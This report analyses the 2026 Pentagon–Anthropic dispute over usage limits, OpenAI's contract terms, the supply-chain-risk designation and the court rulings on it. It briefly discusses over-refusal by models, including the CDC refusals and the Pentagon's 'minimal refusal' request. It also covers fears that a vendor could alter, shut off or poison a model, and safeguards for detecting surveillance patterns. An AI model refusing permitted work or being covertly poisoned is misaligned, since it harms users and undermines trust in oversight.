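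A developer can also train a model to decline certain requests, and can add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. These safeguards operate on every request, whether or not anyone is monitoring. But the model receives only text, so it cannot confirm that a user has a warrant or a commander's approval. The developer can retrain the model to refuse more or less, but the Pentagon can do so itself only if it has the weights, as it would with an open model. Pentagon staff can measure refusals by trying requests, but outsiders cannot because they have no access to the military versions.

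### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic's two exceptions

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told his staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", in which a model does not behave as its makers intend.

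The demand on Anthropic was therefore part of a general policy. It affected Anthropic first because its models were already on classified networks, under older terms. The newsletter commentary *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, calls the all-lawful-uses term highly unusual. It may be, but the Pentagon rarely needed such a term before, because suppliers such as rifle makers do not publish usage policies for their products.

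*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) set out Anthropic's position on 26 February. Amodei, the company's chief executive, accepted that the government makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He wanted to keep mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons out of the contract, and said they had never been part of it.

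He opposed mass surveillance on principle, because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, but he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, was mostly technical. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

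Hours before Amodei published his statement, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department had no interest in either use. DW quotes him as adding that mass surveillance of Americans "is illegal". The two sides still couldn't agree on written terms, partly, it seems, because they meant different things by "surveillance". If the word means tapping Americans' phones without a warrant, Parnell was right that the law already forbids it. Amodei also meant buying records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, and using AI to assemble them into a picture of each person's life. He argued that much of this was legal only because the law had not caught up.

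The other part was about authority. Even if the Pentagon never planned to use a model for something the supplier had ruled out, agreeing to the exception would mean accepting that suppliers may set exceptions, and Hegseth had just ordered his department to stop accepting that.

On the night of 25 February, officials sent Anthropic what CBS News described as their best and final offer, according to Common Dreams. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The Pentagon has not published the offer, so outsiders cannot check the complaint. Amodei said officials had threatened to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to force the safeguards' removal by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He pointed out that one threat implied that Claude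 was a danger and the other that it was essential.

Anthropic did not give way, and on 27 February Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. He said that American troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". He allowed six months to move the work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic later challenged the designation in court.

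### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

While the two sides argued over hypothetical uses, the military was already using Claude in operations. TechSpot reports that it was used in the operation against Maduro but does not describe what it did there. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that President Trump announced airstrikes on Iran less than a day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted about his company's Pentagon deal. According to Biddle, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". He presents this as happening despite Hegseth's ban, though the six-month handover period may explain it.

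Using a model to identify targets would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's terms. Under Amodei's definition, a weapon is fully autonomous only if no human takes part in selecting and engaging the target. A model that proposes a target to an officer falls outside that definition, even if the officer approves the target after a few seconds. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, describing modern warfare as largely a matter of people behind monitors making complicated decisions about fast-moving situations. The article also mentions concerns about over-reliance on AI, which neither of Anthropic's exceptions addressed.

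Anthropic also seems to have known little about what was happening. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike that killed schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. A supplier that does not know this would have trouble enforcing its exceptions, whatever the contract said.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". The next day OpenAI announced three "red lines", saying its technology could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a social credit system. The company said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

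The published clauses are narrower than the red lines. They begin by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", which is close to what Hegseth had demanded of Anthropic. The Pentagon may not use it to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", but this ban does not apply where neither the law nor the Pentagon's rules require human control. The limit on high-stakes decisions also covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

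The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities", meaning existing surveillance laws and orders. A lawyer could argue that almost any monitoring is constrained in some way, or that information sold on the open market is no longer private.

After a public backlash, Altman approached Emil Michael at the Pentagon, and the two sides agreed on extra wording that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The wording also records the Pentagon's understanding that this covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including when it relies on commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using its services.

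This addition comes close to Anthropic's position on surveillance. In one respect it goes further, because the new clauses omit the word "mass" and so seem to protect individuals as well as populations. Oddly, the Pentagon accepted this within days of punishing Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI presented its limits as a reading of existing law, which let officials say they had conceded nothing. Personal hostility may also have mattered, since Hegseth later called Amodei an "ideological lunatic".

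The legal force of the added wording was uncertain at first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the parties had not formally signed it. The Intercept (2026) objected that month that OpenAI and the government were withholding the contract, which it considered the only proof that mattered. In September an OpenAI spokesman told Biddle that the signed agreement did reflect the red lines, but The Intercept's objection is still fair for most of the contract.

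OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards. It runs the model only in the cloud, keeps control of its classifiers and says it will not supply a version without safety training. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a copy of the model on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. This is a good argument for a drone that must keep flying when an enemy jams its communications, but a weaker one for a system in a data centre that picks targets and sends coordinates to a missile.

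OpenAI also promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government use the system, with safety researchers "in the loop". The amendment of 27 February, which Biddle obtained, allows the company's engineers to work in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings", where they will see far more of the military's work than a supplier normally does. But their job under that clause is to help staff install and use the system, and it is unclear whether they can stop a use they think breaks the terms. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might answer this, but the government blacked out all of it.

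OpenAI says the older standards will still apply if the government changes its rules, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published text only partly supports this. Its reference to Directive 3000.09 is dated, but its reference to "Department policy" that requires human control is not. NSPM-11 has since directed agencies to stop suppliers from altering systems that troops depend on. Under that rule, OpenAI probably could not keep "running and updating classifiers" at its own discretion and would need the Pentagon to approve each update.

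### Google and xAI

Much less is known about the terms for Google's and xAI's models. Both companies reached follow-up agreements for classified networks soon after the break with Anthropic, but the government had not released those contracts by September. Biddle found no oversight section like OpenAI's in the Google and xAI documents he received, but one may still exist, because the unreleased contracts are the most likely to contain it.

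The 2025 prototype agreements show what the companies promised to do for the Pentagon. Google, for example, was to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on using it responsibly, though the seminars would not limit how the military used it. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a plan, which Hegseth announced at SpaceX, to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

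The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and six other companies are for "lawful operational use". TechSpot reports that several of the companies have said their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Emirates 24/7 adds that one unnamed contractor's agreement requires human oversight in certain situations. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab, but no public document shows whether Google or xAI received them.

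### "Minimal refusal rates"

Contractual permission for a use has little practical effect if the model refuses to help. This presumably explains why the Pentagon asked OpenAI for specialised models with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase comes from a disputed document obtained by The Intercept, an updated contract labelled P00003. OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording, and a Pentagon representative later said that no active contract contains the phrase, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. However, a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003, without establishing which version of the text that was.

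A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, so it depends on what people ask. OpenAI's public chatbot refuses to help plan a specific attack or choose targets for a strike. Both tasks are part of a targeting officer's job, so a model that always refused them would be useless to her. Anthropic made a similar adjustment well before the dispute. When it announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, it listed fewer refusals when handling classified material among their advantages.

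Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the request for "minimal refusal" probably meant little or no safeguards on the model. The phrase alone doesn't settle whether she is right, because it doesn't separate refusals of legitimate work from refusals of prohibited work. A better clause would set a low refusal rate for a list of approved tasks and a high one for a list of prohibited tasks. The Pentagon and the developer could test both rates before each new version went into use.

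### One request, four layers

In a hypothetical case, a US military command buys phone location data from a data broker. Each row has a device number, a place and a time, but no name. After a protest outside a base, an analyst asks a model to find every phone that was there and list where each one is overnight, which in effect produces a list of the protesters' home addresses.

In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as covering data it could buy. Military intelligence staff still need an authorised purpose for collecting information on Americans, and a peaceful protest should not provide one. But the Defense Department's own staff decide whether a purpose qualifies, and no judge has to approve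 the purchase.

If the contract contains only an "all lawful uses" term, the analyst may go ahead once the department's lawyers agree. OpenAI's first wording leaves room for argument over whether purchased data is private and whether a single search is unconstrained. Its March addition bars the search much more clearly, because following phones home from a protest is deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. If the analyst were instead looking for one foreign agent's phone, Americans would be in the file only by accident, so the word "deliberate" would probably allow that search. Anthropic's exception may not cover the protest search, because it is unclear whether tracking a few hundred protesters counts as "mass" surveillance.

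The developer's usage policy makes no difference if the contract overrides it, which is what Hegseth's memo was meant to achieve. The model itself might refuse to analyse location data if an analyst mentions a protest. If she asks only where each device spends the night, the task looks like routine sorting of a table of coordinates. The model could recognise that the coordinates are in Ohio, but a court-approved search for a spy's phone would look much the same. Mass surveillance could also consist of thousands of such requests, each unalarming on its own. Detecting it would require examining the pattern across many users, which the developer can do only if the military lets the developer's cleared staff see the logs.

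### Whose decision should it be?

Hegseth argued for government control at a Senate hearing at the end of April, comparing Anthropic's position to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", according to Financial Express. He is right that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A lab's limits also reflect the views of whoever runs it, and the next owner might have worse views.

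But the comparison does not fit what Anthropic asked for. Anthropic ruled out two categories of use before signing, which is closer to Boeing stating that a plane isn't safe above a certain speed. It did not ask to approve targets or missions. Congress is also elected, but it has barely legislated in this area, so when the Pentagon insists on every use the law allows, appointed officials end up making most of the decisions.

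A supplier's right to choose what it sells is the least controversial part of the dispute. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon may pick contractors who share its outlook, and offered to help it switch to a replacement. If several labs can do the work, a refusal means some delay and loss of quality, but the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, as it did. The case for letting a supplier refuse is weaker if one lab is far ahead or all of them impose the same limits, because a few companies would then be making defence policy. That concern is a poor reason to use the Defense Production Act against a company whose competitors are eager to sell.

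The phone-location case supports the complaint that "lawful" is too loose. OpenAI answers that its contract preserves today's rules. That protects against later loosening, but it would also preserve any gap that exists today, and only the specific words about commercial data closed this one. The complaint is less convincing for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon has a review process and a testing requirement for them. The main worry there is that the central standard is vague and officials can change it.

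Pentagon officials worry most about a supplier's veto in the middle of an operation. Suppose a model helps to defend a ship against a swarm of drones, and the only fast enough response is one that no human approves. The commander would have no time to ask the developer whether this counts as a fully autonomous weapon. Vague exceptions or a model that refuses unpredictably would be dangerous here. But the evidence that Anthropic's limits caused such trouble is thin. Amodei said that, to the company's knowledge, the limits had not held back the military's adoption of Claude, and Central Command's reported use of it for targeting suggests that they allowed a great deal. The officials' worry is a better argument for precise limits and tested behaviour than for no limits at all.

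### Bills to put the limits into law

Congress could settle much of this for every supplier at once. If it banned a use, an "all lawful uses" term would stop covering that use without anyone renegotiating a contract. A statute would also be harder for the Pentagon to bypass than its own policies. Hegseth's January memo set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. As written, that power could extend to parts of Directive 3000.09.

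The most advanced proposal is in the Senate's draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Armed Services Committee finished revising on 10 June 2026. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and also draws on one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

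The draft would turn the directive's review process into law and make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would keep a central file of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it would not ban fully autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

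It would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which would leave it with far fewer people to carry out this new legal duty.

The draft is weaker on surveillance, where the Arms Control Association finds its protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin have introduced bills, and Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well as from launch decisions. The draft therefore does least about purchased data, which Amodei used to show that the law was out of date, while doing most about autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon already has a policy on.

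None of this was law by early December. The House and Senate still had to agree on a final defence bill, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the outcome uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and Iran. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers were also trying to attach new restrictions on chip exports. The Pentagon is going ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for the bill, and in a memo published on 3 December it set milestones for the command by next October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

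Any bill that has not passed dies when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He could reintroduce his text with a better chance of getting it through the committee, though Trump could still veto the resulting bill.

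## The supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic and the court rulings

After Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk rather than just ending the Pentagon's purchases from it. The label normally suggests a hostile or compromised supplier. He issued separate designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. It won in California in August 2026, which voided one designation, and lost in Washington in September, which left the other in force.

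### The two laws

Both laws deal with the danger that someone will tamper with technology the government buys. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, arose because Congress worried in 2010 that a globalised electronics industry had left military networks open to counterfeit parts and malicious code. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is the part of the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) that Hegseth used. It gives the heads of executive agencies, including the Pentagon, a similar power over their own purchases.

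| | § 3252 | FASCSA (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might tamper | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| How | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What an exclusion covers | Pentagon purchases for national-security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | An agency's purchases of information technology and related services |
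| Required steps | Consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder will do, and explain this to Congress | Make similar findings, and give the supplier notice and a chance to reply first unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court | The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |

Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Both laws bind an agency's buyers and, through their contracts, the contractors and subcontractors on that work. Neither law lets an official forbid private companies from dealing with the supplier in their other business.

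### A week from threat to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records as undisputed that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term.

At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Pentagon, that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This ban went well beyond either law. Taken literally, it would have stopped an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer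 passengers' emails.

The Pentagon did the paperwork afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth made the formal determinations the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove the company's products from all their systems.

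Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an "approval role" in operations, used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also said its leaders had questioned a military use of Claude that their contract allowed.

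Some of these complaints had a basis. Michael later declared that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. They may have meant this as a concession, but no commander would want to phone a supplier during an attack. The complaint about questioning is weaker. An Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor about an operation, but nothing in the record shows that anyone at the company tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection.

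### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation. On 27 August she ruled for the company on almost every claim.

By then the government had abandoned its main technical argument. Anthropic's evidence was that an installed copy of Claude does not change, and that the company cannot read the military's prompts, alter the copy or switch it off. Each update is a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud hosts test before it is installed. The government offered no rebuttal. On 17 March Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates.

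The remaining risk was that Anthropic would poison a future version, which any AI supplier could do. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its case against Anthropic in particular now depended on its loss of trust in the company.

Lin held that a loss of trust does not satisfy § 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. If stubborn bargaining were enough, the secretary could apply the label to any vendor he found difficult.

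Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He asserted that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on one from Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin thought Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

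On free speech, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial motive for the punishment, and whether officials would have done the same without them. Michael had cited the company's conduct in the press in his memo, and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally found Anthropic to be a national-security risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "we are very close here". The government argued that officials would not have kept negotiating if they had wanted to punish speech. Lin inferred that they were willing to make a deal quietly once they had made a public example of the company.

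The judge also ruled that the government had violated due process by acting without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond. She rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers because she found the argument too weak.

Her most persuasive argument is that the punishment was too broad. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, and fear that a military model might be poisoned cannot explain why the federal housing-finance agency had to stop using Claude. She is less convincing when she treats the government's later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model as proof that officials never feared the company, because an agency could distrust a supplier in a targeting system and still want its help finding software flaws.

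### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The FASCSA case went to Judges Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. They acknowledged that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions" and that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they thought this was mainly "financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. They weighed this against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

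Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing on 19 May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply equally to the models replacing Claude. Katsas's 25 September opinion, which Rao joined, contains a better argument because it concerns something Anthropic does.

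Katsas held that training models to decline certain tasks, as Anthropic does, amounts to "manipulating" the product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate" must also involve a bad motive because it ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Katsas replied that the definition uses the word twice, once for tampering with a product and once for the effect on how it works, and that it does not imply bad intent in both places. He therefore considered what a supplier does to a product's function and set aside the supplier's reasons.

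He then applied this to the military. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as finding Anthropic "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". He noted that Claude had already refused some tasks for government users and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure what to expect.

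Lin, by contrast, found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy on the military. Both findings can be true, because the company cannot access an installed copy but could train the next version to refuse requests. There is little evidence that it would. The refusals in Lin's record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. Still, the Pentagon's tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in some rare combat situation, and the crew of an air-defence system would discover it only then. This is a good reason to test more thoroughly or buy from another supplier, but whether it justifies a formal finding of supply-chain risk is a separate question.

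The majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had in some sense been harmed, but found "no causal connection" between the two. In its view, Hegseth acted because the contract talks had failed. This explanation fits the FASCSA designation better than the orders Lin reviewed, because failed contract talks with the Pentagon are a more natural reason to exclude a supplier from Pentagon work than to ban it across the whole government.

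The judges excused the lack of advance notice because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. They also noted that Anthropic could respond afterwards. The Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months is hard to reconcile with such urgency, though a military at war could not have removed it immediately.

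*Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, in The Vanguard USA, reports that Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as saying that earlier notice "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This is the weakest step in the ruling, because it gives the least protection to a supplier facing an official who has already made up his mind. In August the same court had taken a stricter view in a case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". It held that the government must show such a company its unclassified evidence and let it respond first, unless there is a particular need for urgency.

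Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that any contractor in Anthropic's position would now have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

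The wording supports the majority's view that the statute can reach an American firm, because Congress wrote "any person" instead of "adversary", the word in the older law. Whether ordinary product design counts as manipulation is a harder question, and Henderson is right about the consequences if it does. On Katsas's reading, the Pentagon could probably also call OpenAI's classifiers and safety training manipulation if it had a dispute with that company.

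The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone would now be a supply-chain risk. That seems unlikely, since FASCSA concerns information technology. The law firm's other example, a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying its bills, is closer to what the act covers.

### Living with both judgments

Lin set aside the § 3252 designation and stopped the agencies from carrying out the wider bans. She had no power over the FASCSA designation, because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit review designations under that law. She expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Anthropic by lawful means, and the D.C. Circuit then held that FASCSA was a lawful means. The judges disagree about why Hegseth acted, but neither court has to follow the other.

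A hypothetical software company shows where this leaves contractors. It writes maintenance software for the Air Force and sells a similar product to airlines.

- It should not use Claude to write or run the Air Force software. If its contract includes the standard FASCSA clauses, it may also have to look for Anthropic products in its subcontractors' tools, report them and remove them.
- It may use Claude for its airline customers, because Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic has no legal effect.
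- It may offer a product that uses Claude to the Treasury, which Lin barred from enforcing the president's order. The Treasury can still choose something else.
- Its payroll office is in a grey area. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that whether the restrictions reach administrative work will depend on the case.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as active and to check what they certify to their customers. A cautious company may well decide that dropping Claude everywhere is cheaper than proving that it was never used on the Air Force project. The designation could then have some of the effect of Hegseth's unlawful ban without anyone enforcing the ban.

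On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026), the company argued that the ruling puts American businesses at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Appeals courts rarely grant such requests, though the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve the odds. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with how the panel described the questions in April. The petition was still pending in November.

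The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so it could now resume, and a second appeals court could rule on the question of retaliation.

### Leaving Claude

The civilian agencies moved fastest. On the evening of the president's post, or within days of it, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a shared government platform, the personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The nuclear-weapons agency inside the Energy Department issued stop-work orders. Lin later found that the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies had unlawfully ended their use of the company's products. She found too little evidence that five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had made a final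 decision.

The Pentagon had more to replace, because contractors had built Claude into their own systems. Staff were reluctant to switch, but officials claimed in August that the replacement was nearly complete. If that is right, the department largely met its own deadline. Lin's injunction did not prevent the switch, since she never required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Nobody has published a comparison of how well the replacements do the same work.

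The government never fully stopped working with Anthropic. The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model, and Anthropic briefed several agencies on the model and gave government partners access to it. The D.C. Circuit majority dismissed this continuing work as limited, a description that the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer disputes.

Anthropic told Lin that more than 100 business customers had contacted it because they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another company's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" in total 2026 revenue.

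Anthropic made these estimates as a litigant, and the worst case they describe mostly did not happen because Lin blocked the broadest measures within four weeks. The government pointed to the company's strong growth in the spring, but Lin gave that little weight because she reasoned that her injunction had protected the business. However, the injunction did not cover the FASCSA designation, which has been in force since March. The growth therefore suggests that Anthropic can survive exclusion from Pentagon work, and that most of the damage it feared would have come from the broader bans.

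### Former officials against the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit's docket lists briefs for Anthropic from former senior national-security officials, former heads of the armed services and 149 former judges (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA and the Pentagon, joined another brief for the company. When Anthropic asked for a rehearing, Panetta and the national-security officials backed it again, as did a group of Catholic theologians. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the supporters argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the government's lead in AI.

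The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that the institute filed the only brief on the government's side. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argues that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk for operations even if it does not intend sabotage.

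Both arguments have merit. The former officials know how much the agencies need good suppliers, and most have no contract to win. But judges usually leave questions about national advantage to the executive branch, so the officials' argument may carry more weight in Congress. The institute is right that good intentions do not make a product dependable. Its argument supports taking Claude out of critical systems, but the Pentagon already had ordinary ways to change suppliers.

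The government answers that its ordinary purchasing powers might not reach Anthropic as a subcontractor. This point deserves more attention than it got, because Claude had entered the classified networks inside Palantir's platform. Lin observed that Michael's memo never mentioned the problem and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf products, and barring a company takes a formal process. A narrow instruction to the contractors running classified systems might have been enough, but Hegseth left no record of considering one.

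### What other labs learned

Lin quoted 38 employees of major AI companies who feared that the punishment would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. Trade associations for government contractors told her that their members feared similar treatment. These are predictions by people who supported Anthropic, and no public evidence has established that another lab dropped a safeguard or kept quiet because of the designation.

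The later agreements for "lawful operational use" are not clear evidence of this, because Hegseth had already ordered that language into every AI contract in January and the companies had commercial reasons to sign. OpenAI obtained stricter wording on surveillance days after Hegseth denounced Anthropic, which points the other way. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities, but neither company filed a brief there under its own name, perhaps out of caution or reluctance to help a competitor.

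The damage to trust is easier to see. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then called it a hostile party within days of a failed negotiation. After the September ruling, Michael wrote that "the hammer of justice has smashed" the company's arguments. Officials may now wonder whether the next supplier, once the military depends on its product, will also refuse a term they regard as essential.

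The designation also creates a practical safety problem. The military needs labs to say when a model is not reliable enough for a task, but Michael's memo treated Anthropic's questions about the use of Claude as a sign of risk. An engineer at another company who notices a problem may now ask a lawyer before telling the military. The Pentagon could reduce that worry by promising in its contracts not to treat good-faith safety warnings as evidence of disloyalty. It could also follow its own rule by having the intelligence under secretary assess the risk, rather than the official who negotiates the price and terms.

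## Voluntary testing of models by the Commerce Department

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has access to unreleased models only if their developers agree. Unlike the Pentagon, which can punish a supplier it distrusts, CAISI has no power to punish companies. Its staff have tested leading models before their public release and found flaws that the companies then fixed. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work carries the older name.

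### From two developers to five

The centre started under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST, its parent agency. The agreements continued under President Trump, though MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated them to reflect his administration's priorities.

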